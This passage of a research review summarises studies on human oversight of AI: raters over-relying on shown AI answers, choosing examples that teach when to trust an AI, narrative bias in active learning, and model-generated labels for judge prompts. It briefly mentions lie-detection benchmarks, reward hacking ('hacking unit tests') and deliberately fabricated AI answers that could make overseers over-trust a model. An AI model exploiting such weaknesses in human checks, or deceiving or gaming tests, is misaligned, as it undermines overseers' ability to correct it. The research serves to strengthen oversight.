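Neither of the 2026 studies tested quotations on their own. They showed people possible answers instead, with the model's explanations.

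Xu and colleagues gave raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where raters improved by 17.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). On questions it had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The two answers mainly helped raters accept correct answers and did little to help them notice mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but there is no sign that raters did worse with the AI's help than without it.

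Shi and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. They hoped that the alternatives would help raters notice when the model's first choice was wrong. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, raters' majority votes were right only 20.6% of the time with this assistance, compared with 36.7% without it. On items that Sonnet got right, assistance raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

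These changes nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy moved only from 62.5% to 61.7%, even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. If human and AI errors were unrelated, people would be right in 62.5% of the cases Sonnet got wrong, matching their overall accuracy. Unaided people already fell well short of that, and seeing Sonnet's answers made their errors overlap more with Sonnet's. As a result, the accuracy of a perfect router falls from 78.0% with unaided raters to about 72.4% with assisted ones.

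Errors were still less correlated between a person and a model (about 0.41) than between two models, Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). A second model is cheaper than a group of raters, but it is more likely to miss the same mistakes as the first. Raters lose part of this advantage when they are shown the first model's answers.

In Liar's Bench, a test of whether people can tell when a model is lying, the list sometimes included the right answer when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, but raters rarely chose it. Only 11% of those who picked a listed answer picked the right one, whereas random picks from a list of three would have been right a third of the time. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its explanation for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. On detailed plans from a benchmark of AI agents, accuracy at recognising unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

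Both groups also tried splitting each task into smaller questions and leaving the uncertain ones to people. Xu and colleagues found that this helped with some factual questions and long texts. But in the low-confidence test set, it produced no correct answers on the 17 deception items. The model had written questions about the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The paper is inconsistent about whether raters saw the model's proposed answers, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of hiding them.

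In Shi and colleagues' version, raters clearly did see proposed answers. On questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Across all tasks, raters were right on 21.8% of the items Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% unaided.

There are reasons not to treat these results as evidence against showing quotations alone. The explanations came from a model that had already proposed an answer, and raters had no separate set of sources to judge by. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the assistants couldn't search the web, even on factual tasks where the comparison model could. On one such task, showing candidate answers reduced people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a model is being deceptive, may also have no web page to quote.

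Shi and colleagues also can't show that raters were assigned to the conditions at random, so differences between the people in each group may explain part of the results. At one stage, older responses gave the unaided group about seven votes per question on one task, compared with three for the assisted groups. More votes make a majority more accurate, and this imbalance alone had reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The researchers removed the older responses before the final analysis. They consider showing evidence without a verdict a promising approach to test next.

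### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who saw an AI's answer and then tried to check it. Each question had two options and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would already know the answer. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

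In the first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, exactly one of which the AI had answered wrongly when asked directly. They made a first guess, questioned the AI in a chat and then revised their answer. (The paper names GPT-3.5 in its account of the chats but GPT-4 elsewhere.) Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's original answers every time (p = 0.007).

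Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both options before the chat, and they moved less towards the AI's answer than the other half did. The average shift would take someone who began at 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on questions that the AI had got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. The planned tests found no overall benefit.

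Participants reached the right answer 72 times on questions the AI had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the AI itself argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining what they learned from several questions. This approach may not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

The second study gave people web access and more time. Each of the 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. This list was a kind of selector because it directed people towards certain evidence, although it did not choose the sources.

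The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 participants, accuracy was slightly lower with the suggestions (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The 39 later participants, who had different instructions and a bonus for correct answers, showed no clear difference. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

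In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and one of GPT-4's suggestions was to check what those words meant. A participant who did so would confirm part of GPT-4's argument but learn nothing about which translation was right.

In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have treated support for any part of the argument as support for its conclusion. This is plausible, but the randomised trial didn't include a group that researched the questions before seeing the AI's answer. Some wrong answers may also have seemed better supported online, so people could have become more confident in them without any bias towards the AI.

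A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those in the main study, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost all of them. Scores in the main study clustered around GPT-4's own accuracy, as we would expect if most people usually followed the same AI answers. The separate group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is inconclusive, but the group's average suggests that seeing the answers may have done little to improve accuracy.

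Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 trial by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This can raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting mistakes, and the advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

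### When it helps to show the verdict

The results from Jain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when a verdict is worth showing. Let a be the share of cases on which the AI is right. If raters respond as they did to the 280 doubtful sentences, the expected accuracies in percent are:

quotations only: 79.3a + 64.0(1 − a)

quotations, reasoning and verdicts: 86a + 45(1 − a)

AI without people: 100a

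Showing people quotations alone gives the highest accuracy until a reaches about 74%. Above about 76%, using the AI's verdict without asking anyone is best. Between those values, showing people the verdict is best, but by less than a percentage point. For the sentences that went to people, a was 60.5%.

This estimate assumes that raters would respond to easier sentences in the same way, which is probably not exactly true. It also uses individual ratings, and majority votes could move the crossing points. Still, the third wave of trials fits the general pattern. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some displays with verdicts did better than quotations, but the AI alone did better than either.

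Someone without gold labels doesn't know a. The AI's confidence is a good substitute only if it is well calibrated, which it was for these sentences but not for the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used. A set of 100 anchor labels from randomly chosen doubtful cases would help, because an observed share of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 76%. Choosing the best display takes more labels, because the differences between displays are smaller and each display needs its own raters. Jain and colleagues had gold labels for every sentence when they chose both the threshold and the best display.

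The evidence for hiding the AI's verdict is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Verdicts with reasoning caused over-reliance both with and without a bonus, and the full output also made practised raters less accurate. Results from Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion on very different tasks, although their study design was weaker. Quotations clearly helped in one comparison, but the benefit had disappeared by the third wave. If raters' judgements are meant to be an independent check on the AI, hiding its verdict makes sense even where quotations don't improve accuracy.

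When the verdict was hidden, the quotations still came from a run that had reached it. None of these four papers compares such quotations with ones chosen without regard to any verdict. The display with two opposing outputs came closest, but it also included both sides' reasoning and verdicts. It was twice as long as the next longest display, so raters may have stopped reading. A more informative trial would show only the quotations from both sides and separately test how raters do when the quotations are misleading.

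## Trials with human learners: choosing examples that show when an AI fails

The quotations in the fact-checking trials helped raters with one sentence at a time. Someone who checks the same AI's work every day could also learn in advance which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong, and a short set of worked examples is a natural way to teach this. But without ground-truth labels, nobody knows for certain which cases the AI gets wrong. A selector can ignore the AI's errors and pick examples that represent the pool, or it can replace the labels with something else, such as a teacher's judgement or the AI's own confidence.

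### Examples that represent the pool

A *prototype* is a typical item that stands for many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, choose prototypes so that the small set resembles the whole pool as closely as possible. They measure the difference between the two with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. For a pool of n items x and a set of m prototypes z, its square is

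MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where k is a measure of how similar two items are, and each sum runs over all pairs. The first term depends only on the pool. The second lowers the distance when the prototypes are similar to many items, and the third raises it when they are similar to each other. The method picks prototypes greedily, as STRICT does, but it needs no labels.

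Suppose a pool contains 90 questions about history and 10 about chemistry, and k is 1 for two questions on the same subject and 0 otherwise. If a share s of the prototypes are chemistry questions, the formula reduces to 2(0.1 − s)². With five or fewer prototypes, a set that includes a chemistry question is no closer to the pool than a set of only history questions. Someone who studies five prototypes could therefore see no chemistry questions, and an AI that fails all of them could look perfect.

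Kim and colleagues try to fill such gaps with *criticisms*, which are items that the prototypes represent badly. For each item they calculate

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

This is the item's average similarity to the pool minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes under-represent items like x, and a large negative value means they over-represent them. The method picks items with f far from zero as criticisms, with a bonus for variety. For pictures of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and dogs in costumes.

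Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* list conditions under which the step-by-step search for prototypes achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. The strictest requires the similarity between any two different items to be below roughly 1/n³ of an item's similarity to itself, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items that is about one billionth, so the guarantee covers only pools in which every item is almost unrelated to the rest by the similarity measure used. The search may still work well on other pools, but experiments would have to show that.

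The evidence from experiments on people is limited. In a pilot by Kim and colleagues, four men sorted pictures of animals into groups. They were right 87.5% of the time when prototypes and criticisms represented each group, 75% with prototypes alone, and about 55% with randomly chosen pictures or with all of them. Each man gave 18 scored answers. If these were spread evenly over the four displays, adding criticisms produced about two more correct answers across all four men. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a similar task in which criticisms from the same method slightly lowered the score, from 53.2% to 50.6%. Another method, which ranks pictures by how much a program must alter them to change the classifier's decision, scored 55.0% with prototypes alone and 57.1% with criticisms.

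People who choose teaching examples themselves also seem to aim for coverage. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach someone an invented species. Each species varied gradually from one extreme form to another. When participants could pick only one picture, they most often chose the midpoint (26% of trials), followed by the two extremes (12.5% each). With two pictures, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the middle.

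The researchers compared these choices with four rules, using a vision model to measure similarity. In the table, 0 and 1 are the extremes of a species, and positions are averages over three species:

| Rule | What it looks for | Three pictures chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypicality | Pictures with the highest average similarity to the rest | 0.38, 0.40, 0.50 |
| Joint representativeness | A set that leaves every picture close to some chosen one | 0, 0.50, 0.88 |
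| Diversity | The largest total distance between chosen pictures | 0, 0.44, 1 |
| Representativeness plus diversity | The highest sum of the two | 0, 0.50, 1 |
| People's most common choice | | 0, 0.50, 1 |

Ranking pictures one by one by how typical they are produces three near-copies, because pictures similar to a typical one are also typical. Joint representativeness, alone or combined with diversity, matched people's choices best overall. But Qiu and colleagues didn't test learners, so their study describes how people choose examples, but not whether those examples teach well.

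Coverage also has a more basic limitation for oversight, which is that neither typical nor unusual cases are necessarily ones where the AI errs. A set that covers the pool will include the AI's failures only if they correlate with the features used to measure similarity and are common enough to be selected. An advantage of coverage is that experts need to label only the chosen examples, not the whole pool. The labels then show whether the AI was right on those examples, but one correct answer in a region where the AI is right 60% of the time is a poor guide to the rest of that region.

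### Lessons about when to trust the AI

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose examples by how much they would improve the joint decisions of a person and an AI. In their model, the person either answers a question alone or lets the AI answer. The person starts with some habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each lesson then attaches a piece of advice, "trust the AI" or "trust yourself", to an example zᵢ and a region around it. It applies to a new case z if

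K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

where K measures similarity and γᵢ marks the edge of the region. If several lessons apply, they vote, and those from more similar examples count for more. If none applies, the person falls back on the old habit.

The best advice for an example depends on whether the person or the AI is expected to do better on it. The selector tries each remaining example with regions of different sizes, keeps the combination that removes the most mistakes from the joint decisions, and repeats. A region that is too small teaches little, while one that is too large mixes cases that need different advice. In the strictest version, every case in a region must have the same best advice. The mistakes that remain after m lessons are then at most

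0.63 × mistakes after the best m lessons + 0.37 × mistakes with no lessons

If a person would make 40 mistakes untaught and 10 after the best possible lessons, the method guarantees no more than 21.

All this requires true labels for the whole teaching pool, because the selector uses who was right on each case. It also requires information about where the person tends to err. In one simulation, people were more accurate than the AI but used it too readily. Without lessons, their accuracy was 16.7 points below that of an ideal policy. Thirty lessons reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the selector had full information, but only to 13.5 when it lacked information about the person's errors.

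Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 workers from Mechanical Turk to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. They deleted one supporting sentence from each passage to make the task harder and give workers a reason to use the AI. A program sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as soccer and politics, and the researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

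Fifty workers received nine lessons, each on a different topic. In each lesson, they answered a question, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended advice. Next they saw two examples that marked out the region, along with the region's most important words, and wrote a rule in their own words. During the test, they could consult these rules and press a button to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer.

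A second group had no lessons but saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group studied examples selected by LIME, a method that highlights the words behind a model's answer, without any description of the regions. The scores (F1) measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100:

| | Lessons from the new method | No lessons, AI's answer visible | Lessons from LIME |
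|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| When the worker answered | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| When the worker let the AI answer | 50.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |

Taught workers did as well overall as untaught workers who could see the AI's answers. They did better on the questions they answered themselves, but worse when they let the AI answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so workers who chose at random when to let it answer would have averaged 46.7% on those questions. The taught workers scored 50.7%, which is within the margin of error of random choice. Their better score on their own answers may therefore come partly from choosing easier questions, and little from knowing the AI's weak topics. The comparison is also uneven because, as Mozannar and colleagues point out, untaught workers might have let the AI answer to save effort when its answer matched their own,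 which would have removed some easy successes from their score on the questions they answered themselves.

The researchers read the rules workers had written, without looking at their test scores. Half of the taught workers identified the right topics. The other half wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, such as "AI is good at people" when the real topic was musicians. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the others 53.5 (p = 0.01), although this may be because careful workers are better at both tasks. Only 14 of the 50 workers in the LIME group found the right topics.

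This difference between the groups doesn't show that the method chose better examples, because the two groups also saw different explanations. No group received the same four-step lessons with examples chosen for coverage. The paper makes that comparison only in a simulation, where an artificial learner classified small pictures with an AI's help:

| Number of lessons | New method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
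| 0 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 96.5% |

Choosing examples based on where the AI fails reduced the number of lessons needed, but with 14 lessons, choosing them for coverage worked equally well. This is encouraging for methods that select examples without labels, although the advice attached to each example still came from true labels and the simulated learner followed every lesson perfectly.

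A more serious limitation is that the trial with workers used a simulated AI. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real question-answering model and found only a few small regions where it failed. They replaced it with an AI that was perfect on some topics and useless on others so that they could tell whether a worker had learned the right lesson. If only half the workers worked out a pattern this simple, fewer would probably notice that a real model is right 85% of the time on one topic and 70% on another. As AI systems improve, their remaining failures may also become too scattered to describe in a short rule.

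### When a teacher's labels reverse the lesson

Without true labels, a selector could use a model-based teacher to judge whether the person or the AI was right. In an invented example, a region contains 20 yes/no items. The AI is right on 12 and the person on 14, so the correct lesson is "trust yourself". The teacher is wrong on only 4 items, all of which the AI also gets wrong, and the person is right on 3 of those 4. The teacher therefore marks the AI right on 16 items and the person right on 12, which gives the wrong lesson, "trust the AI".

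By the teacher's labels, all 4 shared errors count as successes for the AI, which raises its score to 16. The person loses 3 points for correct answers and gains 1 for a mistake that the teacher also made, which leaves 12:

| | Person | AI | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Trust yourself |
| Teacher's labels | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Trust the AI |

Someone who follows the new lesson gets 12 items right instead of 14. The feedback on those 3 items is also misleading, because it marks correct answers as wrong.

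A more accurate teacher than the person or the AI is not enough to prevent this, because the teacher in the example is right on 16 items. What matters is who was right where the teacher was wrong. For yes/no items,

AI's apparent lead = AI's true lead + 2 × (P − A)

where P is the number of the teacher's errors on which the person was right, and A the number on which the AI was right. In the example, this gives −2 + 2 × (3 − 0) = 4.

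If the teacher's 4 errors had instead fallen on items at random, the person would have been right on 2.8 of them on average and the AI on 2.4. The AI's apparent lead would then average −1.2, so the lesson would be weaker but usually still right about which of the two is more accurate. The trials by Shi and colleagues showed that a model tends to share more errors with another model than with a person, so replacing true labels with a model's labels will tend to make the AI look more trustworthy than it is. The theorems about imperfect teachers don't cover this case, because they assume that no label is wrong.

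A small number of anchor labels can help if experts choose the right items to label. When the person and the AI gave the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item cannot affect which of them did better. To check a lesson, experts therefore only need to label items on which the two disagree. For a large region, a random sample of these disagreements would be enough to estimate which of them is usually right.

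Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could cause the same problem deliberately. By fabricating the AI's answers during the lessons, that person could teach workers to rely on the AI in any situation the person chose. A biased teacher can have a similar effect unintentionally.

### Examples chosen by the AI's uncertainty

Another substitute for labels is the AI's own confidence. In *active learning*, a person labels the items on which a model in training is least confident. Some versions also show the person the model's prediction and an explanation, so the person gradually forms an impression of how good the model is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, point out that this impression can be wrong because the method can't deliberately select mistakes the model makes with confidence. They call the gap between the performance the person sees and the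 true performance *narrative bias*.

They illustrate it with a made-up set of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. Even after 140 questions, the model was still selecting points near the red clusters it had already found. It confidently classified the undiscovered clusters as blue, so the person never saw those errors. On this task, the model's F1 score (from 0 to 1) was on average 0.34 higher on the items it selected than on a separate test set. Choosing items that were also representative of the pool reduced the gap only to 0.30.

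However, a model usually makes more mistakes where it is unsure, so questions about those items should often make it look worse than it is. This happened on 12 of the 15 ordinary datasets the researchers tested. To create confident mistakes, they then reversed the labels in 10 of 100 clusters in each dataset and gave the affected items 25 times the normal weight. The questions then overstated the model's performance on all 15 datasets. The experiment shows that heavily weighted clusters of confident mistakes can make a model look better than it is, but it doesn't show how common such clusters are.

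For someone learning when to trust an AI, the type of failure matters as much as the overall error rate. Suppose an AI has low confidence on 100 items and gets 30 wrong, and has high confidence on another 900 and gets 90 wrong. A learner shown only low-confidence examples sees a 30% error rate, well above the true 12%. The learner becomes too suspicious of the AI in general but sees none of the 90 high-confidence mistakes, which make up three quarters of all its mistakes.

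As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues summarise the whole model in a short list of rules, usually between 5 and 30, and let the person look for wrong ones. For example, one rule for hepatitis patients predicted death for anyone aged about 39 to 48 with an alkaline phosphatase level above 73. A doctor could reject this rule without waiting for the model to select such a patient for labelling. On the red and blue points, training on the mistakes found this way gave an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for questions chosen by uncertainty.

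However, the supervisors in these experiments were programs that found mistakes by comparing the rules with the true labels. A real overseer would need to know the subject well enough to do the same. The summary can also leave out the exceptions where the model fails. Because this method searches for mistakes, its examples make most models look far worse than they are. They are useful for teaching where a model fails but are a poor guide to how often it fails.

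### Refining a prompt without gold labels

People can also try to learn where an AI fails by looking through its output and correcting what seems wrong. In a study of this habit by He and colleagues, who call it "prompting in the dark", 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to sort tweets about COVID into five levels of sentiment. GPT-4o's labels were meant to match each participant's own judgement, so the participants decided which answers were right, but they had not yet written any down.

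Participants worked in a spreadsheet with space for a description of the task, a list of rules and some labelled examples. In each cycle, the model labelled either 10 or 50 tweets, and the participant reviewed the results and revised the prompt. Everyone completed at least four cycles. Participants labelled 50 new tweets by hand only after finishing their cycles, and the researchers used each person's labels as the gold labels for scoring every earlier version of that person's prompt.

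On average, accuracy rose only from 54.2% with the first prompt to 55.3% after four revisions. It improved for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one, about what we would expect if the revisions made no difference. A single tweet could change a participant's score by two points, so some of the individual rises and falls were probably noise. Participants still rated the tool 6.4 out of 7 on average for helping them improve their prompts, so such ratings can't replace a test of accuracy.

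Looking at more output may have helped. Six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per cycle ended with a better prompt, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. But the groups are too small to confirm this, and the participants who saw 10 started with better prompts, which left them less room to improve.

Explanations from the model did not help. Only two of the eight participants who read them ended with a more accurate prompt, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. Those who read them also revised their rules less. The researchers counted two people who chose not to use the explanations offered to them among the twelve, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

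The explanations may also have affected the gold labels. Participants who read them agreed with each other more in their final labels (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than those who didn't (0.19). He and colleagues suggest that people moved towards the model's judgement when they were supposed to be teaching it their own. This could explain why the group with explanations had more accurate first prompts (59.0% against 51.0%). The researchers attribute that difference to chance, because the first prompts came before any explanations. But they scored those prompts against the final labels, which the explanations could already have influenced. If so, gold labels collected after people have worked with a model will overstate how well it matches their original judgement.

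Automatic optimisation did no better. He and colleagues gave the participants' examples to DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts and selects examples for them, and tried four of its methods. With about 11 labelled examples per participant at the end of the session, the resulting prompts were right between 52.8% and 53.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the participants' own final prompts. The researchers think DSPy had too few labels.

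They recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before writing any prompt. The system could then hide the labels and show only the score, so that early decisions don't stop people from changing their minds about the task. A set this small can't confirm the one-point gain in this study, because if two prompts differ in correctness on 20 of 100 items, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about nine points. People could still use the score to notice when their revisions had made a prompt much worse.

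## Model experiments: worked examples without true labels in a judge's prompt

In the study by He and colleagues, people wrote labelled examples into a prompt so that a model would sort tweets as they would. Developers often steer judge models the same way, by including a few outputs with the verdict each deserves. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, describe such judges as a standard way to score open-ended answers, so people increasingly see an AI's outputs only after another model has graded or sorted them. While a misleading example shown to one rater affects that rater's verdicts, one in a judge's prompt can affect the verdict on every output the judge grades, including outputs that no person will read.

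If nobody has true labels for the examples, a model has to label them. Experiments have had mixed results on how much harm its wrong labels do in a prompt.

### Labels that predict one another

The algorithm that Wen and colleagues use to label a pool without supervision is called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It relies on the idea that a model trained on enough text already has concepts such as "correct" and "helpful", even if it answers badly when someone asks it directly. ICM looks for a set of labels that fits one of these concepts. Its score is

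U = αP − I

where P adds up the log-probability of each label given all the others, I counts contradictions, and α is a weight. If the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, each one is easy to guess from the rest.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying
- C: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
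- D: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

Hacking unit tests means getting a program past its automatic checks without making it work. A contradicts B, and C contradicts D. The table adds invented probabilities and uses α = 50, the researchers' starting value.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 95% | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
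| A and C | 80% | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| B and C | 30% | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All four | 98% | −4.0 | 4 | −8.0 |

Labelling B and C true scores badly because no single idea explains both labels. Labelling all four true gets the best score, even though it contains two contradictions (the formula counts each one twice, once in each direction). When every label is the same, each is trivial to predict, and this can outweigh the penalty. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

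1. Label a few randomly chosen items at random (eight usually works well) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items with a logical link to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and choose the pair with the highest score.
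5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls slowly.
6. Repeat.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape a bad start. It is also necessary because each new label adds a negative term to P. With α = 50, a label that the model gives a 90% probability lowers U by 5.3, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. The search would keep such a label 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% of the time after a hundred steps. When the search rejects too many labels, the researchers reduce α to 20 or 30, a choice that doesn't require true labels.

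The search is fairly robust to wrong initial labels. When the researchers made all of them wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps can relabel early items. The repair step matters more on some tasks than others. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every item the same label when the task was to compare pairs of chatbot answers, but rarely did so when the task was to judge whether claims were true.

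### How ICM compares with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems, judging claims about common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on separate items:

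| Task | True labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.1% | | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chatbot answers | | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% | | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on the three tasks that had them. It also beat labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained on a great deal of human feedback.

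ICM's 2.5-point advantage over crowd labels is weak evidence that it would beat a careful panel of annotators. Each training item in that comparison had a label from only one person, whereas the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. The advantage is also smaller than the margin of error for each accuracy, which is about three points on the 933-item test.

The blog posts are closer to the situation that makes ICM attractive for oversight, where people can't supply good labels. Five annotators did the task, and human accuracy on 100 sampled test items was 60%, about 20 points below the model trained on ICM's labels. But we can measure the model's accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

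The models may also have seen the benchmark answers during their original training. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, but they argue that memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results because the models scored only 48% to 60% on the first three tasks without examples. This argument is weak, because ICM's success shows that a model's score without examples can greatly understate what it has learned. A test on Anthropic's own chatbot training data is better evidence, because the models' original training data did not include it.

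In that test, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then used its scores to train a chatbot. This chatbot did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model graded both chatbots, so this comparison also relies on a model judge. On benchmark items with known answers, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. The difference was clearest on two hard sets of questions, where the reward model trained on human labels was 66% accurate and most of the others were close to guessing.

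### Why coherent labels can be wrong

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task they expected it to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model already has a standard for good poems, and the unlabelled poems contained no information about this person's taste.

Many oversight tasks have a rule of this kind. For example, a company may want a judge to reject any customer-service reply that promises a refund without a manager's approval. A model that has never seen the rule could instead label replies by how polite and complete they are. Those labels would be consistent with each other, and each would be predictable from the rest, but they wouldn't be based on the refund rule.

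A model can also produce wrong labels for a concept it has learned. In the example with the four claims, the labels "A and C" are the reverse of "B and D" and break no logical rule. They score lower only because the model rates honesty as less harmful than lying. If training had taught it the opposite, the same search would select the wrong labels. Similarly, a model can choose the popular misconception every time without breaking the rule that two different answers can't both be true.

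Wen and colleagues cite Farquhar and others (2023), who argued that many prominent features of a text can satisfy logical consistency, so a method that looks for consistency may not recover the model's knowledge. ICM therefore also requires predictability. On three of the benchmarks, it worked far better than an older method that used consistency alone (91% against 63% on misconceptions, for example). But predictability selects for the pattern most natural to the model, which is the true one only if the model's understanding of the task is right. ICM also depends on the model's ability. On misconceptions, it did as well as true labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but moderately worse with the 8-billion one.

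### Wrong labels on familiar tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-7B classified reviews equally well whether the three selected examples in its prompt had true labels, labels from the model, or randomly shuffled ones. In each case, accuracy was about 89.5% on film reviews and 74.2% on product reviews. This was a side test in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, which presents a fast way to estimate which examples will most improve a model's answers.

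A likely explanation is that the model had already learned to recognize positive reviews, so it could use the examples to see the format and the kind of text to expect, and ignore the labels. Zhang and colleagues point to similar results by Min and others (2022). For the sun poems, however, only the labels give information about the rule, so shuffling them would leave the model no way to learn it.

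The experiment is also a mild test of wrong labels. With two possible labels, a random one is right about half the time, so all three examples would be wrong in only about one prompt in eight. A teacher with a consistent bias could do more damage. The selector also chose examples by their estimated effect on a separate set of correctly labelled reviews, which an overseer may not have, so it could avoid examples whose wrong labels misled the model. Even the labels from the model relied on an initial prompt with labelled examples. The score for product reviews is also much lower than in the paper's main tests, where two versions of the method reached about 96 and 97 on a related measure (F1) with the same model, so all three kinds of label may have been working badly.

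Wen and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether Llama models ignore mistakes in their examples. They reversed some true labels at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's labels. Prompts with these labels gave substantially worse results than prompts with ICM's labels. The prompts held as many examples as would fit, up to 160 on one task, and without examples the models had done little better than chance. A model may be able to disregard three odd labels on a task it knows well, but still follow the pattern in 160 labels on a harder task.

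The researchers suspect that ICM's labels work better because they are closer to the model's own understanding. If so, the model would have made many of the labels' mistakes anyway. Repeating those mistakes in a prompt then lowers accuracy only slightly, but the examples can't correct them.

### Reusing the steps of a wrong answer

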